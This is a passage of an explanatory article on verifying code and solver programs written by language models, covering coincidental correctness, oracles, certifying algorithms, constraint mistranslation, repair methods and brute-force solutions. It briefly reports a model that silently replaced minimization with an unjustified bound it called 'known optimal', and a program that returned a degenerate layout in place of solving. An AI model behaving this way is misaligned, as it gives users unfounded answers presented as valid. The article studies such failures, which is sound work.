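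They measured how often this happens in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from Java projects. For each of 395 faults, they added code that detected whether a test reached the fault and whether the fault made a value wrong. For every failing test, they found 38.1 tests in which the fault made a value wrong but the output was still right. In an earlier study of smaller programs with artificial faults, one faulty version passed 3,133 of its 3,155 tests in this way.

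Those ratios do not carry over to mathematics solutions written by language models, which are far shorter than a Java library and may contain different mistakes. The study still gives a reason to test the parts of a solution. Coincidental correctness was more common in tests that exercised a lot of code at once. In two programs the researchers examined more closely, the wrong values always lasted to the end of the faulty function and disappeared later, so a test on that function's output could have caught errors that did not show in the final answer.

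### Who supplies the right outputs

Drawing a new input is easy, but knowing the right output for it may be as hard as solving the problem again. Software testers call whatever distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) surveys the ways of getting one. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. By these definitions, a rule-based answer matcher is nearly sound about final answers but far from complete.

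The most direct oracle is a formal specification. For a program that squares its input i, the specification is that the output equals i². For the perimeter it would be 4*s, and anyone who can write that already has the solution. Many programs are written because nobody knew the answer beforehand. At the other extreme, a crash is nearly always a fault, so the interpreter serves as an oracle without extra work, but it covers very little. Between these two, a person can work out some outputs by hand.

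Testers can also independently write a second program, which Barr and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle, and compare its results with the first program's. This works well for the probability question, where a slow program can calculate the common factor of nⁿ + 50 and n + 1 directly for n from 1 to 100 and compare each result with the shortcut. The slow program cannot handle every n up to 2023!, but the comparison reveals the faulty branch at n = 2.

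The comparison is weaker if the same mistake can enter both programs. A language model that misreads a question will probably misread it in its second program and in its prose too. *ACED* (Lu, Geng and Luo, 2026) starts from this problem. Its method asks a model for many prose solutions and many programs, then takes the most common prose answer as the default. The program outputs can override that answer only when the evidence for another exceeds a calibrated margin. On the GSM8K word problems, one version reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for combining the program outputs directly. Agreement between sources is useful evidence when weighed properly, but it cannot reveal an error they share.

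A tester can also check a program without knowing any correct outputs. Doubling the side of a square doubles its perimeter, so a correct program's output for 8 should be twice its output for 4. The formula s*s fails this test because it gives 64 for 8 and 16 for 4. Barr and colleagues call a rule that connects the outputs of several runs a metamorphic relation, and checking one is a kind of property test. Here the check catches the mistake even though it uses the input 4, for which s*s happens to give the correct perimeter.

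The relation is only a partial oracle, since a program that returned 5*s would pass. Someone also has to think of the relation, and Barr and colleagues regard automating that step as the biggest challenge for the method. A partial oracle may be enough in practice. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires only a decision on whether a given test should have passed. It rejects the common assumption that every program has a single true oracle, because engineers and users can want different things. For example, the original question does not specify whether the perimeter program should return 0 or report an error for a side of 0.

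### Checking one answer at a time

Often nobody needs the program to be right on every input. They need this answer to be right. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of checkers for that purpose. A checker receives a program and one input, and may run the program on other inputs as well. McConnell and colleagues describe what it guarantees:

- If the program is right on all inputs, the checker accepts with high probability.
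- If the program's output on this input is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability.
- If the output is right but the program is wrong somewhere else, the checker may do either.

Checking an answer can take much less computation than producing it. UIUC's *Freivalds Trick and Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2019), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, A and B. To test a claimed product C, the method multiplies B by a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. This takes on the order of n² operations, fewer than any known method of computing the product. If C is wrong, one random column reveals the error at least half the time, and the chance that twenty columns all miss it is less than one in a million.

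Follow-up work used the structure of a problem to deal with errors on rare inputs. McConnell and colleagues give the example of an addition program that is right for most pairs of numbers. Computing x + y as (x + r) + (y − r), with r chosen at random, moves the calculation away from any particular pair on which the program fails. The same method works on the perimeter program that fails only at 73. For almost every r, its output for 73 + r minus its output for r is the correct answer, 292. Comparing that with the program's direct output of 0 reveals the fault. This depends on knowing that the perimeter is proportional to the side.

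A certifying algorithm makes the checker's work easier by returning a witness with its answer, which is extra information that proves that answer correct. For example, a program that returns 6 as the greatest common divisor of 30 and 12 can also return the equation 6 = 1 × 30 − 2 × 12. The checker confirms the arithmetic and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 30 and 12 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A program that wrongly returned 3 would pass a test that only checked whether its answer divides both numbers, but it could not produce a valid equation of this form with integer coefficients.

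Optimization problems often have witnesses too. Suppose the task is to make x + y as large as possible when x + 2y is at most 4 and 2x + y is at most 5. A solver proposes x = 2 and y = 1, for a total of 3. Substituting these values shows that they satisfy both constraints, but not that they are optimal. Adding the two constraints gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y cannot exceed 3. Anyone given the instruction "add the constraints and divide by three" can confirm that 3 is the maximum without trusting the solver or knowing how it works.

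McConnell and colleagues argue for witnesses partly from experience with LEDA, a library of algorithms that two of them worked on. LEDA included a test of whether a network can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent the developers a network that had failed this test, along with a drawing of it that had no crossing lines. The published algorithm was correct, but the code had a bug that took days to find. The developers later changed the program to return a witness for either result.

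Some witnesses take almost no extra computation, because the best algorithms produce them anyway. For the drawing problem, certification made the program two to ten times slower. As of 2010, the best certifying algorithms for a few problems were slower by an amount that grew with input size. The checker can also contain bugs. McConnell and colleagues therefore insist on checkers simple enough to trust, whereas Blum and Kannan's theory allows complicated ones. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) develops a method for proving checkers correct.

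A witness proves only that the output is right for the input the program received. Some witnesses also depend on an assumption about that input. A binary search can show that 7 is missing from a list by returning adjacent entries 6 and 8, but this proves 7 is missing only if the list is sorted. If a question asked for the least common multiple of 30 and 12, a model that misread it as asking for the greatest common divisor could return 6 with a valid witness, although the correct answer is 60.

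## Why a solution that runs can still be wrong

An interpreter or solver works only from what the language model wrote, not from the original question. If the model misstates the question, the interpreter or solver correctly solves a different problem. The run still looks successful because nothing crashes, the output has the right form, and it agrees with the answer the model reports. Witnesses and formal proofs have the same limit.

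For problems with constraints, if the written version mistakenly allows solutions that the question rules out, the solver may return one of them. If it mistakenly excludes solutions that the question allows, any solution the solver returns still follows the rules, but a better one may have been excluded, or there may be no solution left. The answer can also be right by luck, when the mistake doesn't affect the solution that the solver picks.

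### Mistakes in translating the question

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had language models write programs for 100 combinatorial problems, which require searching a huge number of possible arrangements for one that satisfies every rule. They then read the code behind many of the wrong answers. One problem asks for a route on a limited supply of fuel, and the input lists the fuel needed for each move, with a zero meaning that the move needs no fuel. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, wrote a program that treated a zero as "no route here". The program therefore ruled out every move that needed no fuel, and it failed whenever the best route used one.

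Leaving out a constraint has the opposite effect, because it allows solutions that the original question rules out. The previous section gave the problem of making x + y as large as possible when x + 2y is at most 4 and 2x + y is at most 5, which has the answer 3. Suppose neither number can be negative, and a language model omits the constraint on 2x + y. The solver then returns x = 4 and y = 0, for a total of 4. It can even supply a valid proof that 4 is the maximum, because x + y is never more than x + 2y when y is at least 0. The mistake shows only when someone checks the solution against the original question and finds that 2x + y is 8, which is over the limit of 5.

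Language models often left out rules when a problem had a long list of them. If a model encodes only seven of nine rules, the solver finds the best solution under those seven and reports success.

A language model can also add a constraint that the question does not contain, often because the problem resembles a famous one. In the travelling purchaser problem, someone has to buy a list of goods from several cities at the lowest total cost, and may skip cities. Two of the three language models in the study required a visit to every city, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem.

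A program with the right constraints can still return the wrong solution if its objective is wrong. Suppose a factory can make 100 units in total. Product A sells for $10 and costs $8 to make, while product B sells for $7 and costs $3. The task is to find the plan with the highest profit, but the program maximizes revenue. It returns 100 units of A, for a profit of $200, although 100 units of B would give a profit of $400.

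In some programs, the language model adds a limit without justifying it, usually to make the search faster. One of the 100 problems is to find a bus schedule with as few shifts as possible, and the input includes a lower bound on the number of shifts. When Wang and colleagues asked for an efficient program, GPT-5.3-Codex fixed the number of shifts at this lower bound and removed the instruction to minimize. In a code comment, it called the bound the "known optimal cardinality". In most instances no schedule with so few shifts exists, and the share of instances with a correct answer fell from 75% to 8%.

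### A missing case in a probability problem

A program can also handle one case correctly and overlook another. Liu and Xie constructed the probability problem from the previous section, about common factors of nⁿ + 50 and n + 1, to illustrate this. Because nⁿ is equivalent to (−1)ⁿ modulo n + 1, the program has to look for common factors of n + 1 and 51 when n is even, and of n + 1 and 49 when n is odd. A number n qualifies if the only common factor is 1.

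Since 51 = 3 × 17, an even n qualifies when neither 3 nor 17 divides n + 1. Since 49 = 7 × 7, an odd n qualifies when 7 does not divide n + 1. Whether n qualifies therefore depends only on whether n is even and on whether 3, 7 or 17 divides n + 1, a pattern that repeats every 2 × 3 × 7 × 17 = 714 numbers. These four primes are all less than 2023, so 2023! is a multiple of 714. The whole range therefore splits into complete blocks of 714, and it is enough to count the qualifying n in one block.

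Each block has 357 even and 357 odd numbers. The number that qualify is

- for even n: 357 × 2/3 × 16/17 = 224
- for odd n: 357 × 6/7 = 306

The probability is (224 + 306)/714 = 530/714 = 265/357, or about 0.742.

The faulty program compares n + 1 with 49 whether n is even or odd. A language model could make this mistake by replacing nⁿ with −1 instead of (−1)ⁿ. The only difference in the code may be `m = 49` instead of `m = 51 if n % 2 == 0 else 49`.

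| Program | Number used for even n / odd n | Even n that qualify | Odd n that qualify | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51 / 49 | 224 | 306 | 530/714 = 265/357 |
| Faulty | 49 / 49 | 306 | 306 | 612/714 = 6/7 |

Besides running and agreeing with its own answer, the faulty program passes a test of the odd branch, because that branch is correct, and a test of the function that turns the counts into a probability. Only the even branch is wrong, and even there the test value matters. The earlier test at n = 2 catches the program wrongly accepting a number, but other even values give different results:

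- At n = 4, the numbers are 306 and 5, which share no factor. The faulty program compares 5 with 49 and reaches the same verdict, so the test passes.
- At n = 6, the numbers are 46,706 and 7, which share no factor. The faulty program compares 7 with 49 and wrongly rejects n.

In each block, the program wrongly accepts 114 even numbers and wrongly rejects 32, so a random even test value exposes the mistake about 41% of the time (146 out of 357). The two kinds of error partly cancel in the final count, which is too high by only 82. If they had cancelled completely, the program would have output the right probability despite misclassifying many values of n.

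### When error messages run out

When code crashes, a language model can use the error message, such as "undefined variable on line 12", to locate the error and try again. Code that runs produces no error message, even if it represents the wrong problem.

In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had language models translate three kinds of problem into formal specifications for a solver. In the logic problems, the task is to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. In the constraint problems, it is to find values that satisfy a set of rules, sometimes while minimizing or maximizing something. The planning problems require a description of a starting state and a goal. The table shows the number of wrong first attempts by two Anthropic models,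 Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Kind of problem | Wrong specifications | Ran normally | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1,088 | 957 | 88.0% |
| Constraints | 220 | 86 | 39.1% |
| Planning | 187 | 187 | 100% |
| All | 1,495 | 1,230 | 82.3% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of problems. Logic problems account for almost three quarters of the failures, partly because the researchers ran those questions several times. On constraint problems, most wrong specifications did fail visibly. Of the 187 planning failures, 116 came from faulty benchmark questions, but the solutions in the other 71 also ran normally.

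Misinterpreting one word in a logic problem can produce a specification that is wrong but still runs without error. Suppose the premises are "Ana drinks either tea or coffee" and "Ana drinks tea", and the conclusion is "Ana drinks coffee". If "either … or" means exactly one of the two, the conclusion is false. But a plain "or" in formal logic allows both, so a specification that uses it gives the answer "uncertain".

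Vaccarino and colleagues tested a repair method that used only error messages. It raised accuracy on constraint problems by 10.7 percentage points. It made no difference on logic and planning, because almost every wrong specification there already ran without errors.

#### Asking the language model to find its own mistakes

A common response is to have the language model review and rewrite its own specification. But the reviewer has only the question and the specification, the same material that produced the mistake. On the logic problems, the reviewing model criticized all the wrong specifications and 90.6% of the right ones. At those rates, about 23% of the specifications it criticized were wrong, compared with 22% of all specifications, so its criticism was almost no help in identifying the wrong ones.

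The rewriting then broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been right across the runs (1,006 of 8,559). With Sonnet 4.6, it fixed 127 logic specifications and broke 201, and it fixed 6 planning specifications and broke 90. But it helped on constraint problems, where it fixed 151 specifications and broke 20 with Haiku 4.5. Some of that gain probably came from error messages, which this method also passed on whenever a specification failed to run.

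Vaccarino and colleagues replaced the review with fixed rules that don't use a language model. Some rules check the specification's form, such as whether it uses only the names and types that the problem provides. Others run the solver again with a different question. For example, if a logic problem comes out "uncertain", the solver produces one situation where the conclusion holds and one where it doesn't, which may show what is missing. If a set of constraints has no solution, the method removes them one group at a time to find the conflict. A few rules compare the specification with the wording of the question, such as checking that the specification for a five-block problem declares five blocks.

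The language model still writes the repair, but it is now given a specific problem to fix. The method keeps the new version only if it runs and does better on the rule checks than the old one. Repairs broke 110 of 8,528 correct specifications (1.3%). Average accuracy was 12.9 points higher than without repair and 8.7 points higher than with the language model's own review.

Most of the benefit came from using rules instead of the model's own review to find faults. When the researchers kept the model's review and added only an acceptance test for new versions, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on average. Replacing the review with the rules, while keeping the same kind of test, added another 7.1 points. The rules were not especially precise, since they flagged 42.6% of the correct logic specifications. But the acceptance test then blocked 94.6% of the rewrites that would have made a right answer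 wrong.

The method has two serious limits. People have to write new rules for every formal language, after studying how language models fail in it. And a specification that omits a premise, a constraint or part of a goal may run without errors and contain nothing the rules can detect. The forgotten constraint in the x + y problem is an example.

#### Trying again

Another response is to generate several specifications and choose among them. This works poorly if the language model misreads the question the same way each time. On one set of 500 logic problems, three attempts by Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on only 7. Even a selector that always picked a correct attempt when there was one would have raised the average accuracy on logic problems only from 78.6% to 81.3%. The rule-based repairs reached 88.8%.

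Coding agents, which edit software on their own, show a similar pattern. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 real bugs to fix, with five attempts at each. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, submitted a fix every time, but only 44.4% of its fixes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the bugs, all five of its fixes failed. Asking it to state its understanding of the bug before editing raised its success rate only to 46.0%.

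The failed fixes for each bug closely resembled one another, so Mehta attributes these repeated failures to the model making the same misreading each time. However, Mehta compared them with fixes for unrelated bugs, and any five attempts at the same bug are likely to have a lot in common. The 19 bugs with five failures each are better evidence that agreement between attempts does not show they are right.

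### Three ways to write a solver

The language in which a model writes its solution affects how often a wrong answer comes back. To measure this, Wang and colleagues built CP-SynC-XL, a benchmark with 4,577 instances of the 100 combinatorial problems mentioned above. The instances of a problem have different inputs, and one program has to solve them all. The published results cover the 2,565 instances for which a reference solver finished within 256 seconds, so they leave out many of the hardest. The language models wrote programs in three ways:

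- **Python alone.** The language model has to write the search procedure itself.
- **Python with OR-Tools.** The language model states the variables, constraints and objective in Python, and a solver from Google's OR-Tools library does the searching.
- **MiniZinc with OR-Tools.** The language model states the same things in MiniZinc, a language designed for describing constraint problems, and the same solver does the searching.

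A program "returned" a solution if it produced output in the required format within 256 seconds. The solution was "correct" if it also passed the benchmark's checker, which accepted only optimal solutions for optimization problems.

| Language model | Way of writing | Correct | Returned | Correct among returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Python | 29.1% | 47.8% | 60.9% |
| | Python with OR-Tools | 43.9% | 52.3% | 83.9% |
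| | MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 30.0% | 33.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Python | 63.4% | 78.1% | 81.2% |
| | Python with OR-Tools | 70.2% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| | MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 52.2% | 56.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Python | 60.6% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| | Python with OR-Tools | 71.6% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| | MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 54.4% | 58.8% | 92.5% |

With all three language models, Python with OR-Tools gave the most correct solutions, but MiniZinc had the highest percentage of correct solutions among those it returned. Wang and colleagues attribute MiniZinc's result to the checks a solution must pass before it is returned. A Python program can return anything in the right format. In a puzzle about packing squares, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that stopped trying to solve large instances and returned a layout with every square in the same corner. A solver returns only solutions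 that satisfy the constraints it is given, so this cannot happen unless the constraints themselves are wrong. MiniZinc also checks that the description is well formed and that its types match before the solver starts, which prevents some faulty descriptions from producing any answer.

Because of these hurdles, MiniZinc programs return fewer solutions than OR-Tools programs. Both use the same solver, so a weaker solver cannot be the reason. Most of the missing solutions were due to timeouts, which suggests that the language models often wrote MiniZinc descriptions that the solver could not handle quickly. The researchers think the models are less fluent in MiniZinc than in Python.

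MiniZinc's advantage may be smaller than it appears in the last column. If its programs mostly return solutions to easier instances, a higher share of those solutions would be correct even if the language prevented no mistakes. The paper's error rates are also inconsistent. Its main results imply that 7.6% of the solutions returned by GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc programs were wrong, but an appendix gives 12.5%, higher than the 10.6% it gives for Python with OR-Tools.

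The choice between OR-Tools and MiniZinc depends on how much harm a wrong solution would do. At the rates in the main results, GPT-5.3-Codex's OR-Tools programs would return 702 correct solutions and 84 wrong ones per 1,000 instances, and its MiniZinc programs would return 522 correct and 43 wrong. Someone who can easily check each solution would want the 180 additional correct ones from OR-Tools, but someone who has to act on them unchecked might prefer MiniZinc because it returns fewer wrong ones.

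#### Where the wrong solutions came from

The checker rejected 837 solutions from the OR-Tools programs because they did not satisfy its own version of the constraints. Wang and colleagues examined the 12 problems that accounted for 750 of these, and traced every one to the translation of the question. They assigned the solutions to four causes:

- dropped constraints: 282 (38%)
- a mismatch with the checker over how to write the output: 270 (36%)
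- treating the problem as a more familiar one: 120 (16%)
- misreading a special value in the input, such as the zero in the fuel problem: 78 (10%)

Flaws in the benchmark may cause some of the output mismatches. In a problem about matching people for kidney exchanges, all three language models marked an unmatched person by listing that person as their own partner. The checker rejects this notation, but the problem descriptions rarely specify such details. If a reasonable reader could not have known what notation the checker expects, the language model solved the problem and made an error only in notation.

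Language models could revise a program up to four times, but the feedback covered only whether the program ran, used the right format and finished in time. That feedback cannot reveal a missing constraint, because the solver reports that it has found the best solution to the problem it was given, even if that problem is incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked for efficient programs. The typical speed-up was small, between 1.03 and 1.12 times. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of correct solutions changed little. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with OR-Tools, it fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, and among returned solutions alone it fell from 83.9% to 67.8%. DeepSeek's programs more often included limits that seemed plausible but were false. The researchers conclude that a language model should describe the problem and leave the search to the solver,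 unless someone checks its shortcuts separately.

### Comparing the program with the question

Businesses use optimization to plan production, deliveries and staffing, and solving the wrong problem can be expensive. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write solver code for a set of industrial problems and sorted its errors into two groups. In the first, the code failed to run or the solver found no feasible solution. In the second, larger group, the code returned a value but misrepresented the problem. Three rounds of self-correction fixed 66.7% of the errors in the first group and 21.4% of those in the second.

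In one problem, a company could deliver late, so unmet demand in one month carried over to the next, but the description only implied this. The language model's first attempt ran and gave an answer, but it ruled out late deliveries by requiring the stock to be at least zero every month, as is usual in inventory problems.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues trained a small language model to score how well a program fits a question. They trained it on pairs of programs for the same question, where both programs ran but only one gave the right optimal value. To get enough wrong programs, they also damaged right ones, for example by removing a constraint or swapping "minimize" and "maximize". If a new program scores too low, the system searches for a better one, reconsidering first the overall approach, then the equations and then the code.

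On ComplexLP, one of the harder benchmarks, accuracy rose from 41.4% with a single prompt to 82.9%. On the set of industrial problems, it rose from 47.6% to 64.3%. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and older model, wrote the programs, and a stronger model would leave less room for improvement.

The scorer responds to the wording of the question. When the researchers changed one problem to allow fractional quantities of food but kept the same program, the program's score fell from 0.72 to 0.41. But the scorer is far from reliable. Given a random right program and a random wrong one, it scored the right one higher between 74% and 83% of the time, depending on the benchmark. In the late-delivery example, the right version scored only slightly higher than the wrong one, 0.56 to 0.44.

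Matching only final answers can also let flawed programs into the training data, because a program that misrepresents the problem can still reach the right optimum. In one case, the question required an investment of exactly 200,000 yuan, but the program allowed any amount up to 200,000. Investing the full amount was best anyway, so the values matched. Such coincidences seem uncommon in this field. On 100 problems with reference models, 49 of the system's answers matched the correct value, and 47 of its formulations counted as correct after people reviewed the disputed cases.

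*SAC-Opt* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead works backwards from the code. A language model lists the constraints and the objective in plain words and writes code for each. It then describes what each piece of code does and compares this description with the original entry. Suppose the entry reads "use at most 40 hours of labour" but the code requires at least 40 hours. The code may run without errors, but the two descriptions don't match, so the system rewrites only the code for that constraint.

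Across seven benchmarks, this method was on average 7.7 percentage points more accurate than the next best. Removing the comparison step lowered its average accuracy by 8.5 points, while removing the step that uses error messages to fix code lowered it by only 3.5.

This seems to contradict the finding that language models do harm when they review their own work. The narrower task may explain the difference, because the reviewer in Zhang and colleagues' system answers a question about one constraint at a time and rewrites only that constraint after a false alarm. The type of problem may also matter. Self-review also helped on the constraint problems in the study by Vaccarino and colleagues, which resemble optimization problems more than the logic and planning problems do. No experiment has yet separated these two explanations.

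If the language model overlooks a rule when it first reads the question, the rule will be missing from the list, and comparing the code with the list won't reveal the omission. This is a particular risk for rules that the question only implies, such as permission to deliver late. Even after the search in Zhou and colleagues' system, constraints accounted for 15 of the 28 errors that remained in the equations.

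## Programs that find the answer without justifying it

The formula s*s and the faulty probability program are wrong because each computes something other than what the question asks. A program that consists only of `answer = 16` gives the correct perimeter for a square of side 4, but no reason to believe it.

A program can store its answer instead of computing it. Such a program looks the same whether the model recalled the number, as it can in written reasoning, guessed it, or worked it out properly before writing the code.

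Other programs search for an answer by trying candidates one after another and reporting those that work. A search proves its result if it covers every candidate the question allows and the code tests each one correctly, but a partial search gives only evidence, which can be misleading.

### When a search is a proof

Suppose a loop tests whether 61n² + 1 is a perfect square (the square of a whole number) for every whole number n from 1 to 1,000, and finds no n that works. This shows that no n in that range works, because the loop checked every case. But it would be wrong to conclude that no positive whole number works, because n = 226,153,980 does, giving 1,766,319,049². This is the smallest n that works.

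With 4 in place of 61, the loop again finds nothing, and this time "no" is right for every n. The number 4n² + 1 is one more than (2n)² and 4n less than the next square, (2n + 1)², so it is never a square. The loop produces the same output for 61 and for 4, so its output cannot justify a claim about every n.

A short argument can sometimes reduce a question about infinitely many cases to a finite one. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) reproduces a solution by Gemini 2.5 Flash that needed such an argument but didn't give one. The task was to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The model used algebra to find one set, 6 to 11, since 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then ran a script that checked starting numbers up to some limit and found two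 more, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. These three are the only ones, but the model's justification was that the search "strongly suggests" it.

A little more algebra closes the gap. Call the smallest number n. The two products that are added come to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), or 2n² + 6n + 2. The third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), or n² + 9n + 20. The two sides can be equal only if

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20

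which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. That leaves six starting numbers, and the script had already covered them. With this argument added, the same search is a proof.

Mathematicians use this method on a larger scale. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to fewer than 2,000 configurations, then checked those by computer.

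Proving that a value is the maximum requires showing that some example reaches it and that none exceeds it. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues reproduce another problem, about a chess piece that moves like a king but never within its own column. The piece starts in a corner of a 7 × 7 board, and the question asks for the most cells it can visit without repeating one. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 43. It cited a computer search or a hand-drawn route to show that 43 is possible, but only asserted that no route is longer.

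The program does not explain why 43 cells is the maximum. Every move takes the piece to a neighbouring column, so its route alternates between odd-numbered and even-numbered columns. The three even-numbered columns have 21 cells in total, so the route can include at most 22 cells from the odd-numbered columns, for a total of 43.

### Six classes of program

*Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics* (Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow, 2025) studied how often models write programs of these kinds. Five models wrote Python programs for the harder types of problem in ASDiv, a set of grade-school word problems, and three of them also attempted MATH-500. The researchers sorted the programs into six classes. Most of the examples here use the least common multiple of 4 and 6, which is 12.

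| Class | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Calls a library function for the relevant concept | `math.lcm(4, 6)` |
| Primitive | Uses basic operations, because the problem needs nothing more | `5 * 3` for five bagels at 3 dollars |
| From scratch | Spells out what a library function would do | Finds the greatest common divisor step by step, then divides 4 × 6 by it |
| Brute force | Tries possible values without mathematical guidance | Tests 1, 2, 3 and so on until 4 and 6 both divide the number |
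| Disorganized | Strings together steps that do not fit | Defines variables and never uses them |
| No logic | Returns a result without computing it | `answer = 12` |

Al-Khalili and colleagues call the first three classes "grounded" in mathematical concepts and the other three "ungrounded". An ungrounded program's answer can still be justified. The brute-force program in the table stops at 12 after ruling out every number from 1 to 11, so 12 is the least common multiple by definition.

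A grounded program can also be wrong. To explain why Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2 scored poorly with library calls, the researchers examined 20 of the models' conceptual programs and found that 18 used the wrong concept.

The researchers trained a decision tree to classify all the programs by features such as the number of loops, function calls and unused variables. On programs it had not seen in training, it matched the human labels 81% of the time, compared with 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini acting as a judge. The tree recognized only 16% of the disorganized programs. All the labelled programs came from ASDiv, so its accuracy on MATH-500 is unknown.

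On ASDiv, the share of ungrounded programs ranged from 7% for Qwen2.5 to 43% for Llama 3.1. GPT-4 used brute force in 20% of its programs. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the number of conceptual programs fell by half, while brute-force and no-logic programs doubled. Not all of this increase came from recalled answers, since many of GPT-4o-mini's no-logic programs contained a solution in English comments, followed by the result.

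Grounded programs were not consistently more accurate. The table gives the share of right answers for three of the six classes.

| Model | Problems | Conceptual | Brute force | No logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | ASDiv | 90.5% | 77.7% | 85.7% |
| | MATH-500 | 56.5% | 48.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASDiv | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | MATH-500 | 48.6% | 60.2% | 62.5% |
| StarCoder2 15B | ASDiv | 48.0% | 47.6% | 61.5% |
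| | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 25.0% | 46.1% |

These figures do not show that brute force works as well as a library call on the same problem. Each model chose its own method, so the columns cover different problems, and a model may well write down an answer directly when the problem is easy. Some classes are also very small.

### Search in newer models

All five of those models are long out of date, but *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent count. Its benchmark has 329 combinatorial problems, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A model must return a valid arrangement or report that none exists. Brute-force loops made up 60% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's Python calls and 54% of Claude Opus 4.7's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used general-purpose solvers for 58% of its calls.

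These shares are much higher than those on ASDiv, but these problems call for search, so the difference isn't evidence that newer models rely more on brute force in general. Access to Python raised the average accuracy of six leading models by 28 percentage points.

For problems like these, how a model finds its answer often doesn't matter. If it returns an arrangement, the benchmark's solver checks it against every constraint, so an arrangement found by luck is as valid as one found by reasoning. An answer that no arrangement exists is harder to check. The benchmark only compares it with the known answer, which is "none" for 101 of the 329 problems. On those problems, a model that searches for a minute, gives up and answers "none" gets the same credit as one that has ruled out every case.

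Han, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, examined written solutions to 478 mathematical and logical puzzles. All seven models sometimes used brute force where the human solution used insight, though the stronger models did so less often. Brute force was also more common on puzzles whose solution the model could not summarize accurately, which supports the view that models fall back on search when they lack an insight. However, the brute-force labels came from o3, one of the seven models tested.

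### The same models with and without an interpreter

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested whether access to an interpreter makes a model's reasoning worse. They assembled PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which code helps but does not suffice. GPT-5 selected the problems. In a sample, two human annotators both agreed with 76.2% of its selections. The researchers used 1,000 of the problems to compare seven models with and without a code interpreter, on four measures:

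- the share of right final answers
- the win rate, for which GPT-5 compared the two versions' solutions and preferred the one with fewer errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and calculation
- the miss rate, which is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks
- the score from a smaller model trained to judge whether individual steps are correct

The last three measures cover only problems with right final answers. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

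| Measure | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Win rate | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Miss rate | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Step score | 76.7% | 71.1% |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that the models treat a code interpreter's output as a substitute for reasoning, which they call "tool-induced myopia". With the interpreter, the models made fewer calculation errors but more logical errors and unsupported assumptions. The gap between models with and without the interpreter generally widened as the number of calls to it increased. But harder problems may lead to more calls, so this trend does not show that the calls themselves widened the gap.

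Accuracy rose far more with the interpreter for o4-mini (19.3 percentage points) and Claude Opus 4 (12.5 points) than for the other five models, which gained only 1.3 points on average. GPT-5 preferred o4-mini's solutions with the interpreter in 50.9% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4's in 58.6%, but it preferred the other models' solutions without the interpreter in about 55%. On the other two measures of reasoning, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 both scored worse with the interpreter.

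None of the three measures of reasoning is very reliable. GPT-5 judged the comparisons and was also one of the seven models being tested. The miss rate penalizes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. The step scores were highest for GPT-4.1-mini and lowest for GPT-5, the most accurate model, which suggests that the scorer handles long, complicated solutions badly.

The researchers also manually reviewed the ten worst-looking solutions from each model, all with correct final answers, and found that 54.3% substituted computation for reasoning. In one case, Claude Opus 4 had to find a formula for every n and relied on a pattern its code had found for n = 2, 3 and 4. The review supports the researchers' claim that the problem exists, but it cannot show how common the problem is, because they picked the cases most likely to have it.

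The researchers also told GPT-4.1 to treat code results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 preferred these solutions to the ordinary interpreter-assisted ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training GPT-4.1 to prefer fuller derivations worked better, with a win rate of 58.2% and an accuracy of 27.6%.

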